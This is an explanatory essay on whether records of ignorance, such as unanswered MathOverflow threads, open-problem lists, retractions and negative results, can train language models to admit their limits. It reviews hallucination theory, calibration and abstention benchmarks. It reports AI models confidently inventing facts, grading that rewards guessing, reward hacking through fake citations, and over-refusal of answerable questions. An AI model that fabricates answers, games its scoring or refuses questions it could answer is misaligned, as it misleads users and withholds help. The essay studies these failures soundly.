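# Unanswered questions, open problems and failed results as training data for epistemic humility in language models

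## What the sources are and what humility means for a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots answer questions by producing a likely continuation, which they can do whether or not they have the necessary facts. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks when a package will arrive. A model with no access to the carrier's records may still reply that it should come within three to five business days. The model should instead recognise that it lacks the information and say so. Epistemic humility means, roughly, doing this while still answering the questions it can answer.

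People have written a good deal about what they don't know and what they got wrong. Question-and-answer sites keep unanswered questions, mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, journals retract papers, and some researchers publish experiments that did not work. A language model can learn from these records, but whether they make it better at recognising and stating limits has to be tested. A fair test requires being clear about what the records establish and what counts as humility in a model.

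### Four kinds of source

Stack Exchange is a network of websites where users post questions and other users reply; MathOverflow is its site for research mathematics. In 2018 a MathOverflow user asked whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive integers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, which requires both integers to be prime, whereas here a number like 8 (2 × 2 × 2) would also do. Questions like this can go unanswered for years, and researchers have built a dataset, UQ, from such questions. The lack of an answer shows only that nobody who saw the question there wrote one. The question may be very hard, but it may also be dull, badly worded or seen by few people.

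A list of unsolved problems makes the stronger claim that each question is well posed, that capable people have tried it, and that nobody has an answer. The best-known list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. One purpose, according to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), was to show the public that the frontier of mathematics is open and full of important unsolved problems. One of the seven, P versus NP, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs, but nobody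 knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. The post calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news survey of the seven problems, reported in late November that nobody claimed to have solved it.

Retractions concern published claims. A retraction means that the journal no longer stands behind a paper. It does not necessarily mean that the paper's conclusion is false, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or ethical breaches. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on twelve children, which suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. Large later studies looked for the link and did not find it.

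Another source is negative results, from studies that did not find the effect the researchers were looking for. Such a result applies only to the intervention, participants and instrument used in the study. For example, Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, cite a week-long philosophy summer camp that produced no measurable gain in the students' intellectual humility. In their own randomised experiment with 400 people, however, a structured conversation with a language model raised scores by about 0.19 points on a seven-point scale relative to a control conversation, and the gain was still there two weeks later.

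### Four conditions of a question

A question may be unanswered in one place and answered in another, as happened with the MathOverflow question. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, reports that the mathematician Alexander Mangerel proved the statement in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming another famous conjecture, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has since removed both restrictions. None of that work required anyone to post a reply in the thread. If a developer had taken such a thread as proof that the answer is unknown, a model trained on it would have learned to call a known answer unknown.

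P versus NP is different because no human or machine is known to have the answer. A good response says that the problem is open and gives a date for that statement. It can also explain the many things that are known about the problem, even though it can't settle it. Computer scientists know, for instance, that tens of thousands of problems are linked to the search for 300 mutual friends, so that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

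Some questions have no answer as they stand. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected many of them from crowd workers. One, "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", doesn't specify which watermelon. Another asks which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit had not been elected, but Detroit was not elected. More research wouldn't answer either question. A useful reply asks for the missing detail or corrects the premise.

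Finally, the answer may be unknown to the model but known to others. For example, a carrier knows where a package is, and anyone with a clock can work out the time in Tokyo. DeVilling reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute, then withdrew its answer when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. In such cases the model should say "I don't have that information", because "Nobody knows" would be false. A model working closed-book, without search or documents, may also lack a fact that it could look up in seconds if it had them.

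Datasets often group these conditions as "known unknowns", things that people know they do not know. About one in eight of the unknown questions that Amayuelas and colleagues gathered (437 of 3,437) concern unsolved problems. The others concern the future, rest on a false assumption, pose a counterfactual, are ambiguous, or are matters of taste ("How do you describe happiness?"). A model could do well on such a collection by learning the typical wording of a question about next year's stock prices, without getting better at telling an unsolved problem from a merely difficult one.

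### Epistemic humility

Philosophers have studied the nearest human trait, intellectual humility. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define it as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Their opening example is a well-read woman who, when someone mentions an author she has never heard of, says so instead of nodding along. On their account, people own a limitation when they believe they have it, admit it, care about it, and regret it without hostility towards whoever pointed it out. Humility lies between arrogance, in which people are often oblivious to their limitations, and servility, in which they see hardly anything else.

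Whitcomb and colleagues argue that humility requires more than accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs. They give the example of a man who correctly judges his opinions on current affairs to be groundless but holds forth on them anyway. He is plainly not humble, despite his accurate self-assessment. The example applies fairly well to language models, since a model's internal signals may indicate uncertainty while the text it produces shows none.

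In their handbook chapter *Intellectual Humility*, Church and Barrett object that defining humility as owning one's limitations covers only weaknesses. Someone could own every limitation and still boast absurdly about his strengths, which would make him both humble and arrogant. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that this can happen in people who are not fully rational, and they treat the right attitude to one's strengths as a separate virtue, proper pride. Church and Barrett find this implausible, and add that it doesn't address a person who owns his limitations but also doubts his own good judgement for no reason. They propose instead that humility is accurately tracking how well supported one's beliefs are. They give two examples of people who lack humility in this sense. Luke is arrogant because he becomes convinced that there is life on Mars after hearing that there may be traces of water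 there. Thomas is diffident because he starts to doubt that Mars is a planet after reading a flat-Earth website.

Church and Barrett's point is persuasive for judging training data, whether or not it is right about the human virtue. Suppose a training method makes a model admit ignorance about P versus NP but also profess ignorance about the boiling point of water. The method might pass on an account that considers only limitations, even though the second reply misrepresents what the model can do and is useless to the person who asked. The definition that psychologists favour, which Mahjabin and Baten give as the recognition that one's beliefs may be fallible and revisable, has a similar gap, because a model could satisfy it by attaching the same caveat to every reply. But accurate tracking is not sufficient either, as the example of the man who holds forth shows. Epistemic humility here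 therefore means recognising the limits of what one knows and saying so when it matters, without denying what one does know.

Church and Barrett add the qualification that a woman is not arrogant to believe her house is on fire when a reliably honest friend lies and tells her so, because she could not reasonably have known better. Labels such as "open" expire. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a single OpenAI release in October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems, fewer than a tenth of those the system attempted. A model whose training text ends in early November 2026 will class the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, which has been wrong since the proof of 20 November. That is a different fault from overconfidence, and a model can largely avoid it by dating its statement.

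This vocabulary may not apply to software, so DeVilling assesses a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without crediting the model with beliefs or intentions. On that reading, researchers can test for behaviour that corresponds to recognising and admitting a limit, but regret no longer applies. Whitcomb and colleagues allow that a student who cultivates humble dispositions purely for the sake of grades really is humble, though in her the trait is not a virtue. A model that learned to admit ignorance because a scoring rule favoured it would be in much the same position. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, defends the owning account against the complaint that it neglects how humble people treat others, partly by arguing that owning a limitation, properly described, is itself interpersonal. This suits chatbots, where admitting a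 limitation matters because a user may act on the answer.

### Training stages and measures

Developers usually train a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. Unanswered threads, problem lists and retracted papers enter at this stage as ordinary text, with or without labels recording what happened to them.

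Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of questions paired with the responses the developer wants, so someone has to decide how the model should respond to an unsolved question. Amayuelas and colleagues paired each known question with its answer, and each unknown question with a statement that the answer may be unknown, followed by a crowd worker's explanation of why.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a simple rule, such as a check against a reference answer, or a second model, called a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. DeVilling argues that people making these choices prefer confident, complete replies to admissions of ignorance, but he draws on other people's studies rather than measurements of his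 own.

Abstention is a response that withholds a definite answer, whether by a plain "I don't know" or by an explanation of why nobody can settle the question. Over-refusal is abstention on a question that the model could have answered correctly. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

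ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

DeVilling uses a small example to argue that calibration falls short of humility. A model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, so its calibration error is zero, but it words every reply as a flat "The answer is X", which gives the reader no warning that three in ten are wrong. The zero error depends on which confidence one measures. If it is the confidence that the wording conveys, and a flat assertion conveys something close to 100%, then the error is about 0.30 and the measure does detect the problem. Calibration is also limited on open problems, because if a model puts 95% on its answer to P versus NP, nobody can score that answer until somebody solves the problem.

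Researchers therefore tend to count abstentions on unsolved questions. For example, on a test with 100 answerable and 100 unsolved questions, a model might abstain on 90 of the unsolved questions and 30 of the answerable ones.

| | Model abstains | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved questions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Answerable questions | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Recall is the share of unsolved questions on which the model abstains, 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90. Precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unsolved questions, 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

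F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82

A model that abstains on every question catches all 100 unsolved ones, so its recall is 1.00. Its precision is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50, and its F1 is about 0.67. High recall alone is therefore not evidence of humility, and on an evenly split test a middling F1 may not be either.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. Amayuelas and colleagues matched their unknown questions with a nearly equal number of known ones, but most people seldom ask a chatbot about open problems. If the first model abstained at the same rates on a set of 100 unsolved questions and 900 answerable ones, it would abstain 90 + 270 = 360 times. Precision would drop to 0.25 and F1 to about 0.39.

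These figures also don't separate over-refusal from abstaining for lack of knowledge. Suppose the model, when pressed to answer the 30 answerable questions it had declined, gets 18 right. Those 18 were over-refusals. It was right to abstain on the other 12, since it couldn't answer them correctly even though the answers were known to others, but precision counts all 30 against it. F1 also doesn't depend on whether the model's answers to the other 70 questions were correct. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the known questions, counting a response as correct if it contains the reference answer.

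## Theory: why ordinary training rewards answering, and what records of ignorance could teach

A model may fail to admit ignorance because nothing in its training taught it where its knowledge ends, or because its training rewarded guessing anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of both causes. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

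### From classification errors to false statements

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. They then compare generating text with a yes-or-no task that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the items in this task are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid texts, they prove that

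generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training data.

The inequality holds because the classifier can fail in only two ways. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must give all the rejected texts together about as much probability as they have in the training data. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for very little of that total, and most of it falls on errors.

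For birthdays, |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because each person has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The term δ should also be small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. δ measures miscalibration in the probabilities of texts at a single probability cutoff, unlike expected calibration error, which covers confidence in answers at every level.

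### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. With a probability of at least 99%,

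error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least 20% of them wrong. This is an approximation for very large datasets. With δ at zero, the formula gives about 18% for 100 million examples and just under 8% for one million.

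The bound still applies when the training data contain "I don't know". Suppose that 20 million of 100 million examples are singletons, and a developer adds 100 million examples about other people, all answered "I don't know". If users ask about both groups equally often, the singleton rate drops from 20% to 10%, which lowers the bound on the average error. But the model has learned nothing new about the people in the first group, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to abstain on them. Records of ignorance can therefore reduce errors on the questions they cover, but any benefit elsewhere would have to come from generalisation, which the theory leaves out because it treats facts as having no pattern.

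The theory also assumes that the training data are free of errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version counts whatever the distribution of documents contains as fact, with no separate notion of truth. In either version, an old page that lists the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved would count as valid text. The bound applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, similarly says that unanswerable questions prevent any model from reaching 100% accuracy but don't force it to answer falsely.

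### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the tests used to compare models, discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1/365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits uncertainty. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer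 that contains hallucinations.

The incentive to guess is clear, but how much it contributes to hallucination is uncertain. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the work "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the analysis gives both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but includes no experiment to separate them.

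Training on unsolved problems can change whether a model is rewarded for guessing on them, because a grader can mark "this is open" as the correct answer. Guessing is still rewarded on every other question, so a developer who fine-tuned a model on such problems and then optimised it for ordinary accuracy could undo some of what it had learned.

### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading of the mainstream tests. Each question would state a threshold t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, then

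expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

| Probability of being right | Right-or-wrong grading (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30, answer | −0.40, abstain | −6.00, abstain |
| 0.70 | 0.70, answer | 0.40, answer | −2.00, abstain |
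| 0.95 | 0.95, answer | 0.90, answer | 0.50, answer |

(The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

If each question states the confidence threshold t, one model can do well at every level of caution by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Models can be trained to do this to some extent. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the trained models' hallucination rate on a mathematics test fell quickly as the threshold rose. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which the threshold was put in the prompt but the model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds.

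The rule suits questions with known answers better than open problems. At t = 0.9, a model that is 95% sure that P differs from NP would have to assert it. A good response would give the 95% as an opinion and say that the problem is unsolved, which takes knowledge of the problem's status as well as a confidence level.

### Three things a model could learn

Training on records of ignorance might leave a model with any of three things.

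**Memorised status** is knowledge that particular questions are open. A model that has it can correctly report that P versus NP is unsolved, much as it can report the capital of France.

**Hedging by appearance** is a habit of declining to answer questions that look a certain way, such as those that begin "Is it true that every even number...".

**Recognition of limits** is a capacity to tell, on a new question, that the model can't give a reliable answer, whatever the wording.

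All three raise the abstention rate on the training questions, so a test to distinguish them has to use new questions. It helps to include pairs with similar wording where only one question is open. "Is there a fast way to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends?" is open, while "Is there a fast way to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends?" can easily be answered yes. A model that abstains on both is reacting to the wording. The table shows the expected change on each kind of new question, compared with the same model before training.

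| What the model learned | Open problems absent from training | Answerable questions worded like open problems | Ordinary questions it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised status | No change | Still answers | No change |
| Hedging by appearance | Abstains if the wording is familiar | Abstains | No change, unless the wording is similar |
| Recognition of limits | Abstains | Still answers if it can | Abstains |

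The last column matters most for humility, and it requires the experimenter to find out what the model gets wrong when pressed to answer. A stricter test would be to teach the model an answer it lacked. A model that recognises its limits should then stop abstaining on that question, even though the wording is the same.

Even a good score in the last column can mislead, because the subject of a question often predicts whether a model will get it wrong. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this by giving the questions to a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters, or weights. They used it to train a predictor of whether Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion, would answer correctly. They scored this by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen question Llama got right above a randomly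 chosen question Llama got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six datasets the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83, though the predictor's only input was the question.

On one of these datasets, ParaRel, a predictor that read Llama's internal state scored 0.89, while one that used only the question scored 0.83. When Seo and colleagues made sure that no subject appeared in both the training and test questions, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. So Llama's internal state did improve the predictions, and by more once the easy cues were gone, but most of the original 0.89 came from the questions. A predictor offered as evidence that a model recognises its limits should beat a question-only baseline of this kind.

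### Expressions of ignorance as a habit of the text

Pretraining text already contains many admissions of ignorance. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether exposure to them is enough to teach a model when to admit ignorance. They trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early twentieth century. Classical Chinese has many set phrases for not knowing, and the model received no later training that might have taught it when to use them.

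To test whether the model had learned any history, they gave it 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of invented events and 92 that added a fictional deed to a real event. One of the mixed descriptions says that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination of 1057, which is true, and that he presented the art of flying, which is fictional. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faces at each step, so higher perplexity means the text is more surprising to the model. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. They found no complete test description of a real event more than once in the training text, so the difference probably reflects more than recall of whole passages.

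Chen and colleagues then generated 30 to 50 continuations per prompt and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of questions and 3.5% of replies to questions outside the training text, the opposite of what humility would require. The researchers attribute this to a courtesy in the old texts, where ministers open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer at length. The model reproduces the phrase where that courtesy is usual.

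They ran similar tests on seven existing models, also without further training. Four were English GPT-2 models and three were Japanese, ranging from 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models hedged in about 3 to 6% of replies to familiar questions and 4 to 5% of replies to unfamiliar ones, with no statistically significant differences. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, never hedged in more than 0.7% of replies. The largest GPT-2 model's perplexity separated real from invented history well, but the model continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

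Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The three groups of models differ in language, size and test questions as well as in training text, and nobody varied the amount of hedging in one corpus while holding everything else fixed. The hedging test used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions in English, and five of each in Japanese, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The Classical Chinese comparison rests on seven non-independent snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues themselves call that result suggestive. Counting set phrases is also a crude measure of hedging. Two of the Japanese models didn't separate real from invented history at all, so they had little knowledge to express. The models are also too small to show how one hundreds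 of times larger would behave.

A much larger study of more capable models found a similar pattern. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact in Arabic and in English. All five hedged more in Arabic, though the gap varied. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, hedged on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic but on only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English.

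Adding unanswered questions to pretraining text is unlikely to be enough without some signal that ties the words "I don't know" to the model's own state of knowledge. The text is also a skewed sample of human ignorance, since researchers publish failures less readily than successes and corpus builders may drop posts that nobody answered. An unanswered thread usually contains only a question, with no admission of ignorance for a model to imitate.

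### Internal signs of ignorance

For such a signal to work, the model's internal state must differ between questions it can and can't answer. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for a finer distinction, between what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of knowledge would remove. If a model is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", its uncertainty is epistemic, because there is one right continuation. Uncertainty after "Vänern is" is aleatoric, because many continuations are good.

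Nobody can label ordinary text this way by hand at scale, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's confidence as a proxy. They took points in a text where a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure of the next token and gave the same text to a version with 30 or 65 billion parameters. They classed the smaller model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge if the larger model was nearly certain, and as irreducible if the larger model was about as unsure. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the smaller model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the larger model.

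On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the probe reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. A threshold on the smaller model's own uncertainty reached only 0.54, so the probe was detecting the kind of uncertainty and not just its amount. The probe also worked on text unlike its training data, with an AUC of 0.88 on Stack Exchange posts and about 0.8 on computer code and European Parliament proceedings. It did less well on Pythia, a different family of models, where its AUC fell to 0.67 on code. The main figures exclude borderline cases, and when Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from the mid-80s to about 75%.

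They also tried a method that needs no labels. They put a candidate answer in the prompt and checked whether the model copied it, on the theory that a model is more likely to do so when it lacks knowledge. This method reached an AUC of about 0.7 when the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was the smaller model, but did little better than chance on Pythia.

The labels limit what the study can show about open problems. The probe detects that a more capable model would know the answer. If neither model knows something, the method puts it in the same class as text with many good continuations. A model trained on unsolved problems would need to distinguish questions nobody can answer from those with many acceptable answers.

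Later work has moved from single tokens to whole questions. Aijaz and colleagues trained linear probes on three of their models to separate facts the model knew from facts it got wrong in all eight attempts. Using the model's internal state before it produced any answer, the probes reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.58 for question length alone and 0.60 for topic popularity. The controls don't include a separate model that reads the question, the comparison Seo and colleagues found damaging, so subject matter may account for part of the result. Even so, these models probably carry a usable signal of their own ignorance, though the hedging rates in the same study suggest that they use it poorly.

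### Ignorance of the world and ignorance of oneself

The main objection to this approach is that an open problem is a fact about the world, whereas humility depends on a model detecting its own errors. A model could learn the status of every unsolved problem in mathematics and still invent a birthday for an obscure chemist. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) draws this distinction between "model-agnostic" unknowns, which no human knows, and "model-specific" unknowns, which a particular model lacks.

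Seo and colleagues raise the objection against SelfAware, a widely used dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable, whether the question is put to a small model, a large model or a person. Because the labels never depend on who is answering, they argue, sorting the questions correctly requires reading comprehension but no self-knowledge. Status labels have the same weakness. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, its label would change, but models already in use would know no more about it than before.

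On this view, a developer should train on the model's own mistakes. R-Tuning, an earlier method, compares a model's answers with known answers and fine-tunes the model on the results. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024) tries to remove the need for known answers.

A response learned on open problems might carry over to other questions a model can't answer, because the model's internal state may be similar whatever the reason for not knowing. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) gives this some support. A model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it saw during fine-tuning on other unfamiliar questions. If those responses were "I don't know", the model might say so more widely. Aijaz and colleagues found that ignorance also overlaps heavily between models. When the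 list of facts one model didn't know was used to predict what a model from another family didn't know, precision was 0.76 to 0.99. A label that isn't specific to a model can therefore still be right about it most of the time. However, the models didn't know so many of these facts that labelling every fact unknown would have scored only 4 to 22 percentage points lower.

The reply works better for some records than for others. P versus NP is a poor example of an unfamiliar question, because it appears thousands of times in training data and models have learned that it is open. Training on famous problems could therefore teach a model which problems are open without changing how it responds when it really is ignorant. Obscure unanswered questions are more promising if the model can't answer them, but developers can't safely assume that now that AI systems solve open problems in large numbers.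 They would have to test the model on each question, which makes the method similar to training on the model's own errors.

An experiment could test how strong the reply is by training one copy of a model on open problems and another on the same number of the model's own mistakes. It would then compare, on new, ordinary questions, how closely each copy's abstentions match the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

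## Tests of finished models on questions without a known answer

How much a model could gain from records of ignorance depends on how well it already handles questions without a known answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran the broadest test, *AbstentionBench*, which gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstention is the right response to at least some questions. They also made three new datasets by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

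The questions cover six scenarios. The last column shows recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, again for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the smaller models tested.

| Scenario | Why a definite answer is wrong | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | 0.95 |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear, such as which country a question concerns | 0.82 |
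| Answer unknown | Nobody has a documented, agreed answer | 0.79 |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | 0.73 |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine | 0.69 |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue, such as that leopards have wings | 0.53 |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models abstained poorly or unevenly in every scenario except questions with unknown answers. Recall was nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a small set from BIG-Bench that includes unsolved problems and future events. It was close to zero on MediQ, medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

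Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1 Instruct had an average recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

### Reasoning training and training stages

Two of the models were reasoning models, which developers had trained further to write out a long chain of working before answering. The test also included the models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had an average abstention recall of 0.46, against 0.66 for its original, Llama 3.3 70B. For s1.1, recall was 0.43, against 0.71 for its original, Qwen 2.5 32B. The paper reports an average drop of 24%, which matches the average of these two drops in percentage points. In relative terms, recall fell by about a third.

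The loss in abstention extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an average recall of 0.66, about the same as the ordinary models, so the loss may not be inevitable.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Recall in the 70-billion-parameter version rose from 0.49 after pretraining to 0.57 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.67 after training on human preferences. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered it to 0.66. In the 8-billion-parameter version, that last stage lowered recall by two points. These losses are far smaller than 24 points, so rewarding correct answers doesn't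 always lower recall that much.

Supervised fine-tuning had a mixed effect. In the smaller Tülu model, it sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, possibly because the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. This suggests that the kinds of unanswerable questions in the training data matter. But Tülu's data also included the training portion of one of the test datasets, which may have raised some of its scores.

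### Famous mysteries

If models already abstain on nearly all the famous mysteries, another list of them may add little. But Known Unknowns is a very small test. As Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, it has only 23 unanswerable questions, each paired with an answerable one. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, gives the recall of three newer commercial models on this set and two others from AbstentionBench:

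| | Known Unknowns | Altered, unanswerable maths problems | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.7% | 67.9% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 82.6% | 62.3% | 66.7% |

On Known Unknowns, these figures amount to 23, 22 and 19 questions out of 23, so they are a weak basis for ranking the models. The percentages in the other columns suggest samples of about 53 and 27 questions. Still, all three models did better on mysteries than on missing information or false premises, as the older models did.

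Yin and colleagues built a larger test, SelfAware, because Known Unknowns was so small. They took 2,858 questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all considered unanswerable, then added 2,337 answerable ones. In a sample of the unanswerable questions, a quarter lacked a scientific consensus ("Are we alone in the universe?"). Most of the others were matters of taste, philosophy or speculation about the future. GPT-4 had an F1 of 75%, against an average of 85% for two human volunteers, but each figure is based on only 100 questions. A model that abstained on everything would get about 47% on the full set. Larger models did better on SelfAware, unlike on AbstentionBench, perhaps because the comparison started with much smaller and older models. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware out of AbstentionBench because its questions aren't labelled by scenario.

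In *The Impossible Test*, Noever and McKee (2024) found much lower scores on 675 problems, mostly from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems. They presented these as multiple-choice questions and counted "I don't know" as the correct option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it 69% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 23% of the time, about what random guessing among four options would give.

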